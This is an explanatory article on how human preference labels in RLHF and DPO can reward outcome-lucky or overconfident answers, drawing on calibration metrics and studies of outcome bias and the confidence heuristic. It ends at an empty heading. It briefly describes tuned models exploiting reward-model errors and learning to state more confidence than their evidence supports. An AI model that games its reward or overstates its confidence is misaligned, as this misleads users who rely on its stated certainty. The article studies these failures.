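# Human raters who reward lucky or confident answers, and what reward learning absorbs from them

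## How human ratings train a language model, and what a lucky answer is

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's answers and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones they chose. The method works only as well as the raters judge. A rater who prefers an answer because its prediction came true, or because it sounded sure, can teach a model to state more confidence than its evidence supports.

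Suppose a user asks in February whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in March. One answer gives a 70% chance. The reasons given are that inflation has fallen for four months and two members of the bank's committee have called for a cut, but that the bank held its rate in similar conditions a year earlier. Another answer gives a 95% chance because the governor looked relaxed at the last press conference. In March the bank cuts the rate.

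The 70% answer was better given what anyone could know in February, although the 95% answer came closer to what happened in March. Baron and Hershey (1988) described the underlying distinction, between a good decision and a good outcome, as basic to decision analysis. Decisions and outcomes can each be good or bad, which gives four cases.

| | The bank cuts the rate | The bank does not cut |
|---|---|---|
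| **Sound reasoning (70%)** | Deserved success | Bad luck |
| **Poor reasoning (95%)** | Lucky answer | Deserved failure |

A lucky answer is one that proved right although the evidence available at the time did not justify it, or did not justify its confidence. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, uses the label "dumb luck" and warns that people who confuse luck with process end up rewarding luck and penalising sound decisions. A lucky answer need not be a wild guess. If the February evidence supported 70%, the 95% answer favoured the right outcome but was 25 points too confident.

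A single outcome may be very weak evidence about the reasoning behind a forecast. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 150 research runs by AI agents for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes of probability. The runs covered 30 open questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on world events. Runs with a detected error predicted the correct outcome about as often as runs without one. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal errors of process, but 30 questions are too few to establish this. All runs on a question share its outcome, so a few surprises could hide a real advantage for careful reasoning. Still, a rater who judges one answer by one outcome has far less evidence than they had.

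### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow users' questions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally tunes the language model against that reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, in unusual detail. InstructGPT is old now, but developers still follow the same outline.

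About 40 contractors did the rating. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. The ranking gave one preference label for every pair of answers, recording which of the two the contractor ranked higher, so four answers produced six labels and nine produced 36. To save money, usually only one contractor labelled a given comparison. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

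The reward model turns these labels into scores. It is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula connects two such numbers to the rater's choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

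Fitting adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. For each label, the training program computes a loss, −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), and changes the model to reduce it. Suppose the two central-bank answers start with equal scores and the rater chose the 95% one, so the loss is 0.69. If the model then scores the 95% answer two points higher than the other, the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores that answer two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Fitting therefore pushes up the score of whichever answer the rater chose.

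The label does not include the rater's reason. Lambert notes that even when raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, developers commonly reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected". If one rater picks the 95% answer because the bank cut its rate and another picks it for its argument, both leave the same record. The reward model can reproduce their choices only through features of the text, such as the stated 95%.

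In the last step, preference tuning, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, with 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the tuned model's word choices move away from those of the model it started from. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward model, but it doesn't correct them, and no rater reviews the answers to catch them.

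*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The method still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score is now a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model.

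### Measuring stated confidence

To tell whether training made a model overconfident, we need to measure its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and about 70 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, so the outcome of one interest-rate decision cannot show whether 70% or 95% was the calibrated figure.

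Expected calibration error summarizes this in a single number. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in reward models, describes the usual method. Predictions with similar stated probabilities are grouped together, and the gap between average probability and actual frequency is calculated for each group. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%, a gap of 0.15. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error over all 100 answers is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

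*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger expected calibration error, 0.48, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on questions that need several steps of reasoning. But a low error does not prove that a model's predictions are useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day has an expected calibration error of about zero, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

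The Brier score exposes that weakness because it is calculated for each forecast separately before averaging. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. When the bank cuts its rate, the 70% answer scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the 95% answer scores 0.0025. Had the bank held its rate, the scores would have been 0.49 and 0.9025. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Chai and colleagues tested agents on 126 Polymarket questions that resolved around the start of September 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.205, their trained model 0.147, and the human reference forecast 0.134.

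The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true probability. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and saying 95% gives a worse score of 0.2725.

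Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. One example is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, where a lower score is better. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who honestly says 70% would average 0.42, one who says 95% would average 0.32, and one who claims certainty would do best, at 0.30. A developer who builds rewards out of scores therefore has to choose the formula carefully.

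### What raters respond to, and what they know

A rater who prefers the 95% answer may be responding to the outcome, the tone or the reasoning. An experimenter can separate these by changing one and keeping the others fixed. If two groups of raters see the same answer, but one is told that the bank cut its rate and the other that it did not, any difference in their ratings comes from the outcome. To isolate tone, the experimenter can keep the reasons and the number but replace "I think a cut is likely" with "a cut is clearly coming". "I think" is a hedge, wording that signals uncertainty. To isolate reasoning, the experimenter can keep the wording and the 95% but replace the governor's mood with a real argument. The number is partly tone, because "95%" sounds more assured than "70%", but it is also a claim that one can score.

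Raters do respond to reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, compared the features that human raters rewarded in forecasters' explanations with those that accompanied accurate forecasts. Explanations that showed confirmation bias or relied on gut feeling tended to get lower ratings, and their forecasts tended to be less accurate. But the raters did not reward or penalise features in proportion to how strongly each was linked to accuracy.

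Raters' preferences about tone can also reach the model, and they don't always make it sound more confident. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the unknown factors. The researchers suspected that raters had favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference. They did not test the explanation, but it fits how the training works, since instructions affect how raters label answers, the labels affect the reward, and the reward affects the model.

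The outcome can influence a rater only if the rater knows it. The clearest case is a question that has already resolved when a person or program compares the answers. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, made their labels this way, without human raters. They had small language models write two forecasts for each of more than 9,000 resolved Polymarket questions, marked the forecast closer to the outcome as the better one, and applied direct preference optimisation. If the event did not happen, they ranked a 4% forecast above an 8% forecast, regardless of the reasons given for either.

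In the central bank example, that rule prefers the 95% answer whenever the bank cuts rates. If the true chance of a cut is 70%, the 95% answer would win seven comparisons in ten, although its expected Brier score is worse than the other answer's. Squaring the distances would not help, because the same answer in each pair would still be closer and the size of a miss would not affect the result. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) addresses a related danger in comparisons between possible outcomes of an action.

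Training on outcomes still improved forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' experiments. On 2,300 later questions, the average Brier score of one of their models, Phi-4, improved from 0.221 to 0.200, compared with 0.214 for a version trained on randomised labels. The share of very good forecasts (scores below 0.05) rose from 21% to 35.7%, but the share of very bad ones (scores above 0.5) also rose, from 7.26% to 8.87%. The model seems to have made bolder forecasts, which improved its score on average.

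Users can also learn the outcome of advice by acting on it. Many applications let people mark a response with a thumb up or down, and Lambert notes that some developers train on this feedback while others only use it to compare models. Someone who rates a suggestion for fixing a boiler after trying it knows whether the boiler works, but may not know whether the diagnosis was sound or the boiler would have restarted anyway.

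In mathematics, a developer can use an answer key to build preference pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. The key shows whether the final number is right but not whether the derivation is, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out passes as correct. The same problem exists in verifiable-reward training, where a program checks the final answer and no human rates it.

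In much ordinary labelling, though, the rater has no outcome to judge the answer by. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the method, observed that its labelling queries had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two texts were similar. Of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. The raters had not written these prompts, so they could not see how any advice in the answers turned out. Forecasts would eventually have an outcome, but often weeks or months after the rating.

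A rater who chooses an answer isn't necessarily endorsing it as true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and every answer in a comparison may be wrong. The rater has the text and whatever they already know about the subject. Tone can influence the choice more here, because the rater can see it in the wording but would have to leave the rating task to check whether two committee members really did call for a cut.

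## How people rate decisions and forecasts after the outcome is known

Psychologists measured how knowing an outcome changes people's ratings long before language models were trained on ratings. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this effect in five experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decisions in 15 short medical cases. In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded. Another case was identical except that the operation failed and the man died.

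Students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning that the decision and its opposite were equally good. They were told to rate the decision itself and the quality of the thinking behind it. The cases included every relevant probability, so whether the man survived or died had no bearing on whether an 8% risk was worth taking.

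Seven pairs of cases differed only in how things turned out. The average ratings were as follows.

| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Ordering a test too inaccurate to affect treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 |
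| Choosing between two tests (result: disease A) | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Choosing between two tests (result: disease B) | −0.22 | −1.35 |

On average, students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it succeeded. Twenty students each rated seven pairs, giving 140 comparisons. They rated the success higher in 44.3% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9.3%, and both the same in 46.4%.

Ratings shifted most where the outcome revealed least about the quality of the decision. In the last two rows, a physician chose one of two diagnostic tests that were equally good overall, and the patient then had surgery. Surgery for disease B fails in two out of three patients who have the disease, no matter how good the test was. Students still rated the choice of test more than a point lower when the surgery failed.

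Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed a significant bias as a group. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its outcome can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey distinguish between information known only to the decision maker, information known only to the judge, and information known to both. The outcome can legitimately affect the judge's view when it reveals something about what only the decision maker knew. For example, if all we know is that a space shuttle crashed, we can reasonably suspect that someone made a bad decision.

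Suppose a rater sees a forecast of 95% with no reasons attached, and that half of such forecasts come from well-informed forecasters who are right 95% of the time and half from guessers who are right 50% of the time. The chance that this forecaster was well informed rises from 50% to about 66% if the event happens and drops to about 9% if it doesn't. The rater is right to change their opinion of the forecaster in both cases.

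That argument fails once the rater can see everything the forecast was based on. In the central bank example, the 95% answer relied on the governor looking relaxed at a press conference. The rate cut in March does not make that a better reason than it was in February. A rater who now thinks more highly of the answer shows outcome bias.

People can also reasonably use outcomes to learn about similar cases. Someone who draws several red cards from a deck of unknown composition should raise their estimate of how many red cards it holds and bet accordingly next time, but the draws don't change whether their first bet was sensible.

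Outcome bias is harder to identify when people rate a language model's answer. The rater can read the reasons in the text but may not know whether they are complete or whether the facts are right. Giving the outcome some weight is then legitimate, and only the excess is bias. Baron and Hershey suspect that the bias arises because judging by results is a useful rule when we know little else, and people keep using it when they know enough to do without it.

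Hindsight bias is a different error that changes how likely people think the outcome was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story ended and asked them to estimate the probability that people who did not know the ending would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities those people actually gave. A rater with hindsight bias thinks the March cut was obvious all along, so 70% was too low, while a rater with outcome bias can accept that the chance was 70% and still prefer the 95% answer because the bank did cut rates.

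Baron and Hershey told raters the probabilities so that hindsight bias could not explain their results. People who rate ordinary forecasts don't have the true probability, so hindsight bias and outcome bias can both push their ratings in the same direction.

### Gambles, competence and decks of cards

Participants in the medical experiments might have suspected that a physician knew more than the text disclosed, although the students' bias also appeared when the patient decided. Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel for the third experiment, since the person choosing could have no extra information about the outcome. Forty people rated 16 choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. They rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across all such pairs, ratings averaged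 9.91 points higher after a win.

The outcome of the option not chosen also affected ratings. When the man took the certain $200, raters scored his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. These forgone outcomes shifted ratings by an average of 5.03 points, about half as much as the actual outcomes did.

Another explanation is that an outcome may draw attention to particular arguments. A death on the operating table, for example, makes the risk of death stand out as a reason against surgery. The second experiment tested this by asking 41 people how important various arguments were. After good outcomes, people rated arguments in favour as more important when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when a patient had chosen it or when the decision was about a test. The bias appeared in all three kinds of case, so attention explains at most part of it.

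Participants might also have taken "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey left out the ratings of people who said that outcomes should count. They also told participants that the deciding physician never performed the surgery, so a death could not reflect on the physician's surgical skill. The bias shrank to 2.90 points on the 60-point scale but remained significant. It also shifted predictions of the physician's future competence by 3.41 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people who defended using outcomes treated luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

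The fifth experiment is the closest to a case of raters rewarding a lucky answer. Each of 111 students imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for a red card and nothing for a black one. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In two versions of the story, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has a smaller share of red cards.

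Participants became more willing to let the other student choose for them again when that student had weaker reasoning but better luck. Of the 29 who read that the student won both times, 13 became more willing and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Each participant saw only one outcome, so the bias does not depend on asking people to compare the two.

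### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version. On the original scale, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average when the surgery succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

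The effect, measured as Cohen's d (the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings), was 0.77 when the patient had decided and 1.10 when the physician had. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the success would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the failure about 71% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second. The corresponding effects in the original experiment were 0.21 and 0.53, but the change of design makes them hard to compare.

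The replication also found the bias among people who reject using outcomes to judge decisions (d = 0.64), but there were only 44 of them, and the confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08.

The small size of that group may matter more than its result. Nearly all the students Baron and Hershey questioned in their first experiment thought outcomes should not count, but in the replication, average agreement that outcomes should count was above 4 on a five-point scale. Most participants in the replication were applying a standard they endorsed. If people who label answers think the same way, a guideline to disregard outcomes would contradict their own view of the task.

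The experiment's design limits what can be concluded from these figures. Participants rated the decision before saying whether outcomes should count, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Before rating, they also had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have focused attention on the outcome and enlarged the effect. The experiment used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without being told an outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

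### Whether experts are immune

Developers sometimes hire specialists to rate answers in medicine, law or programming, but knowing the outcome can sway specialists too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this on anaesthesiologists. They took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. Reviewers were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was permanent.

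In the conference report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper adds that each of the 112 reviewers saw only one version of a case. The effect appeared whichever way the researchers had changed the injury, so it did not come from some other difference between the mild and the severe cases.

A study discussed at the same conference measured how often pairs of reviewers agreed on the quality of care. Agreement was only slight when the injury was temporary, but fair to good when it was permanent. Cooper notes that this may be because a permanent injury inclines both reviewers to call the care inappropriate. High agreement between raters who all know the outcome may therefore reflect a shared bias rather than good labels.

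More recently, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. They designed the cases to range from excellent to poor care. For each case, they randomly assigned each doctor to learn of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none, which gave them the comparison group that the replication lacked. The table gives the share of doctors who judged the care adequate for three of the cases.

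| Case and intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, almost all of the effect was a penalty for bad luck. Approval was barely higher with a good outcome than with no outcome given, while a bad outcome cut it by nearly half. The chest pain case looks more like a reward for good luck, since three times as many doctors accepted poor care when the patient did well. But that difference is based on small numbers, and the confidence intervals overlap.

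The doctors also showed hindsight bias. Those who learned that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who were not told the outcome. Some doctors may therefore have given harsher ratings because they thought the danger had been easier to see. Plaum and colleagues did not fix the probabilities as Baron and Hershey had, so their figures combine outcome bias and hindsight bias. Case summaries also leave out details, so a doctor could reasonably take a bad outcome as a sign that someone had missed a symptom.

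In the fourth case, a patient with a headache who received excellent care, the outcome made no difference to the ratings. An earlier American study using the same cases had found the same pattern. Raters may disregard the outcome when the quality of the work is obvious. Plaum and colleagues suggest another reason, that the bad outcome was rare and the doctors recognised this whatever they had learned about the patient.

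Training in evaluating incidents seems to help somewhat. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people, including 41 patient safety experts, three accounts of hospital incidents with investigation findings. They varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died. Among the public, 34% recommended punitive measures after a death, compared with 25% when there was little or no harm. Among experts, the figures were 24% and 15%. Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias without removing it, but the expert percentages represent only ten and six people.

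The size of the bias may also depend on the question. Unlike rating whether care was appropriate, saying what people ordinarily do doesn't require judging anyone. Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. The outcome moved those answers less than half as much as it moved ratings of the decision, relative to the spread of each set of answers. In the study by Lea and colleagues, worse outcomes raised ratings of staff responsibility but not of how avoidable the incident was, though the avoidability ratings were high throughout and had little room to rise.

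Experts show this bias too, but its size varies a great deal with the case and perhaps with the wording of the question, so the anaesthesiologists' 30% is not a safe estimate for expert raters in general.

### Forecasts that come true

People may judge a forecast, which states a probability, differently from a medical decision, which is a choice of action. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser described a substantial rise as "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants then read that they had followed the forecast, buying the stock if the forecast probability was high and not buying it if the probability was low, and had ended up much richer or much poorer than they would otherwise have been.

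Collins and Mandel scored advisers' credibility from 0 to 10 by combining ratings of the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and future trust in the adviser. Advisers averaged 6.97 when the stock did what they had called more likely and 3.92 when it did not. In a second experiment with 601 people and forecasts of 25% and 75%, the averages were 5.50 and 2.61.

A perfectly calibrated adviser who says 70% will see the less likely result three times in ten. On these ratings, each of those results would lower the adviser's credibility by about three points. Some of that gap is reasonable, because one of the three questions asked directly about accuracy and participants knew nothing of the adviser's evidence. A miss therefore gave them some reason to trust the adviser less, as it did with the bare 95% forecast.

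The outcome mattered much less when the adviser gave a low number. If the stock rose, people found "about a 20% chance" more credible than "unlikely". If it did not rise, they found "unlikely" more credible. Collins and Mandel's explanation is that people infer advice from a forecast. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, so its credibility depends on whether that recommendation proved right. "About a 20% chance" less clearly recommends buying or not buying. At 70% and 75%, both the word and the number sound like a recommendation to buy, and the choice between them made no difference.

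Stating a number may not protect a forecast from being marked simply right or wrong, because readers seem to treat a 70% forecast as a "yes". In the second experiment, the distance between a numerical forecast and the outcome no longer predicted credibility once Collins and Mandel accounted for whether a clear implied recommendation had proved right. But that test was weak because the numerical forecasts were all 25% or 75%, so every successful one missed by 0.25 and every failed one by 0.75. The experiments also did not compare a 70% and a 95% forecast of the same event, so they can't show whether people reward the bolder of two forecasts that both favoured what happened.

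The nearest evidence on that question concerns numerical guesses. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies suggesting that people care more about being exactly right than about keeping their expected error small. In one, participants learned how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had and predicted the number on the next. The most common count was 5, the median was 4 and the average was 3.2. Predicting 4 would minimize the expected absolute error and predicting 3.2 would minimize the expected squared error, but about 68% of participants gave an answer within half a petal of 5.

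People showed the same preference when they chose between predictions they had not made themselves. In one of the studies, 250 participants saw three models' predictions for the flower task. About 61% chose the model that predicted the most common value, 26% the one that predicted the median and 13% the one that predicted the average. The models were labelled at random, so a preference for a particular label could not explain the result.

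Dietvorst calls the underlying attitude diminishing sensitivity to error: the first unit of error bothers people most, and each further unit bothers them less. Participants rated how happy they would be with their performance on the flower task using a nine-point scale. Their ratings fell by 2.30 points between a perfect prediction and an error of one petal, and by no more than 0.95 at any later step. When the task was to predict the roll of a die, ratings fell by 5.25 points at the first step and by no more than 0.20 at any later one. People showed the same preference in choices that affected their pay. After watching models make predictions on practice trials, they favoured those built with diminishing sensitivity to error.

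Dietvorst writes the penalty for an error of size e as e raised to the power α. Squared error has α = 2. Diminishing sensitivity means that α is between 0 and 1. As α approaches 0, all errors get nearly the same penalty, and only a perfect prediction avoids it. In several of the studies, someone with much milder diminishing sensitivity would also predict the most common value, so that choice does not prove that their α is close to 0.

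These studies did not involve stated probabilities, but we can work out what the attitude would imply for them. Suppose the penalty is the square root of the distance between forecast and outcome (α = 0.5). If the true chance of a rate cut is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an average penalty of 0.63, one who says 95% has 0.45, and one who says 100% has 0.30. Exaggeration lowers the average penalty by more than it does when the penalty is the plain distance.

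A yes-or-no event ends at 0 or 1, so a forecast of 70% can never be exactly right. Participants in one of Dietvorst's studies strongly preferred to predict values that could occur. When a restaurant reviewer had only ever given whole stars, 95% of participants predicted a whole number. When the reviewer had only given half-star ratings such as 3.5, 86% predicted a half-star rating. If raters want the same from probabilities, they will find any honest expression of doubt a little unsatisfactory, whatever happens. But people may not see a probability as a guess at 0 or 1, and Dietvorst's results do not settle whether they do.

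### From these studies to preference labels

None of these experiments compared ratings of a language model's answers from people who knew the outcome with ratings from people who didn't, so applying the findings to preference labels is an inference.

Outcome bias probably also affects people who rate answers for a living or press a thumb button after taking a chatbot's advice. The bias has appeared in students, online workers and doctors, and raters have no obvious protection that these groups lacked. It has also appeared in judgments of both surgery and card games, so it does not seem to require a death or much to blame anyone for.

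Some differences between these studies and the rating of AI answers could also shrink the effect. Most of the participants judged a person, and people may be slower to blame or credit software. An answer about a boiler or a piece of code rarely leads to anything as vivid as a death. And if the user just wanted the boiler to work, they can reasonably count a good result in their rating, even if it is little evidence of how good the diagnosis was.

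Baron and Hershey point out that most of their experiments showed each person both outcomes, which makes the bias look smaller. Many students remembered the rating they had given the same decision earlier and repeated it regardless of the new outcome. Pairwise labelling lacks this protection, because the rater compares two different answers under the same outcome. A rater who prefers the 95% answer after the bank cuts its rate never sees the same pair with the bank holding its rate, so there is no earlier judgement to be consistent with. In this respect pairwise labelling is closer to the replication, where the effects were larger.

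Once a question is resolved, the rater can also see how both answers did, much as the man could see from the roulette wheel what he would have won under the other option. In the gambles, people's ratings depended on both the result of the chosen option and the result of the other one. When a rater compares two answers, knowing both results could lead them to favour the answer that came closer to what happened.

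A forced choice can also magnify a slight preference. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students rated both cases the same in nearly half of the matched pairs, partly because they remembered their earlier ratings. A rater who must choose between two answers cannot record a tie, so if the reasoning seems equally good, a slight influence from the outcome is enough to decide the label.

The design that Plaum and colleagues used would test this directly. Raters would be randomly assigned to learn that the event had happened, that it had not, or nothing about the outcome, and would then compare the same pairs of forecasts. The third group would show how much of any preference for the 95% forecast came from its confident tone rather than from knowing the outcome.

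## How people rate confident and hedged answers

A rater comparing the two central-bank answers in February cannot know what the bank will do in March, but may still choose the 95% answer because it sounds more certain. Psychologists have studied this preference mainly with human advisers, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought that adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence affected how often students thought the adviser had been right about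 whether a stock would rise.

Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident adviser is more knowledgeable and more often right. The assumption can be sensible, since people who know a subject well often speak about it more confidently, and someone who can't check the facts has little else to go on. It fails when an adviser is more confident than their evidence allows. In their 2001 paper "Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?", Keren and Teigen reported a similar preference and argued that people who use forecasts want definite ones.

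### Saying "I am not sure" and giving a probability

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished between an adviser who sounds unsure and advice that describes an uncertain event. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 people. In the first six, online participants predicted the results of basketball or baseball games later that day and received advice about each game from a different person. The advice was always good because it came from betting markets, but the researchers varied its wording. Before knowing the results, participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

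The table compares each wording with an unhedged prediction, such as "The Chicago Cubs will win this game". The examples and results come from two summaries of the research: Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
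| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that the Cubs will win" | The same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| A range of points instead of a single number | No lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Lower |

In two further studies, participants chose between an adviser who made a definite prediction and one who gave an approximate probability. Between 82% and 84% chose the one who gave a probability, depending on the order of the advisers.

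Participants seem to have objected to advisers who doubted themselves but accepted those who described the game as uncertain. That doesn't explain every row of the table, because "probably" describes the game just as "more likely" does, but only "probably" lowered the ratings.

In a later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people act on uncertain advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who made a prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. For an American football game, some participants read only that the model's best prediction was 45 total points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose to submit either their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned money if it was accurate.

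The confidence interval made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. In the ten studies on sports, nine results went in that direction, and five of those were statistically significant. The average increase was about three percentage points. These studies count against a general dislike of uncertainty. They don't show that people like uncertainty for its own sake, because an interval may persuade partly by giving people a way to check their own guess, which looks unreasonable if it falls outside the interval.

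These results are compatible with Price and Stone's because Price and Stone asked students to compare moderate probabilities with extreme ones, whereas most of Gaertig and Simmons's participants compared predictions with and without probabilities. In one of the 2018 studies, the preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was larger. People may therefore like advisers who give a number and also prefer the number to be high. Both central-bank answers give a number, so Price and Stone's experiments are the closer parallel, and they suggest that raters would prefer the 95% answer.

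How people rate confident and hedged answers also depends on the subject. An unhedged prediction about a baseball game may sound naive because everyone knows that either team could win. But the capital of Mauritania is a settled fact, so an adviser who gives a 57% chance that it is Nouakchott is admitting ignorance. Language models answer both kinds of question, and the sports studies are a poor guide to how people rate answers about settled facts.

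Feedback on accuracy may weaken the preference for confidence. Reviewing earlier research, Gaertig and Simmons note that people tend to prefer overconfident advisers to calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily find out who was accurate. Most raters of AI answers can't easily check accuracy either.

When people have only a single forecast to go on, its format may make little difference to how credible they find the forecaster. Collins and Mandel describe experiments by Jenkins and colleagues in which people rated a forecaster's credibility before learning the outcome. The ratings did not differ significantly between verbal probabilities, single percentages and ranges. Collins and Mandel question whether the participants had enough information at that point to judge credibility.

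### Hedges in preference labels

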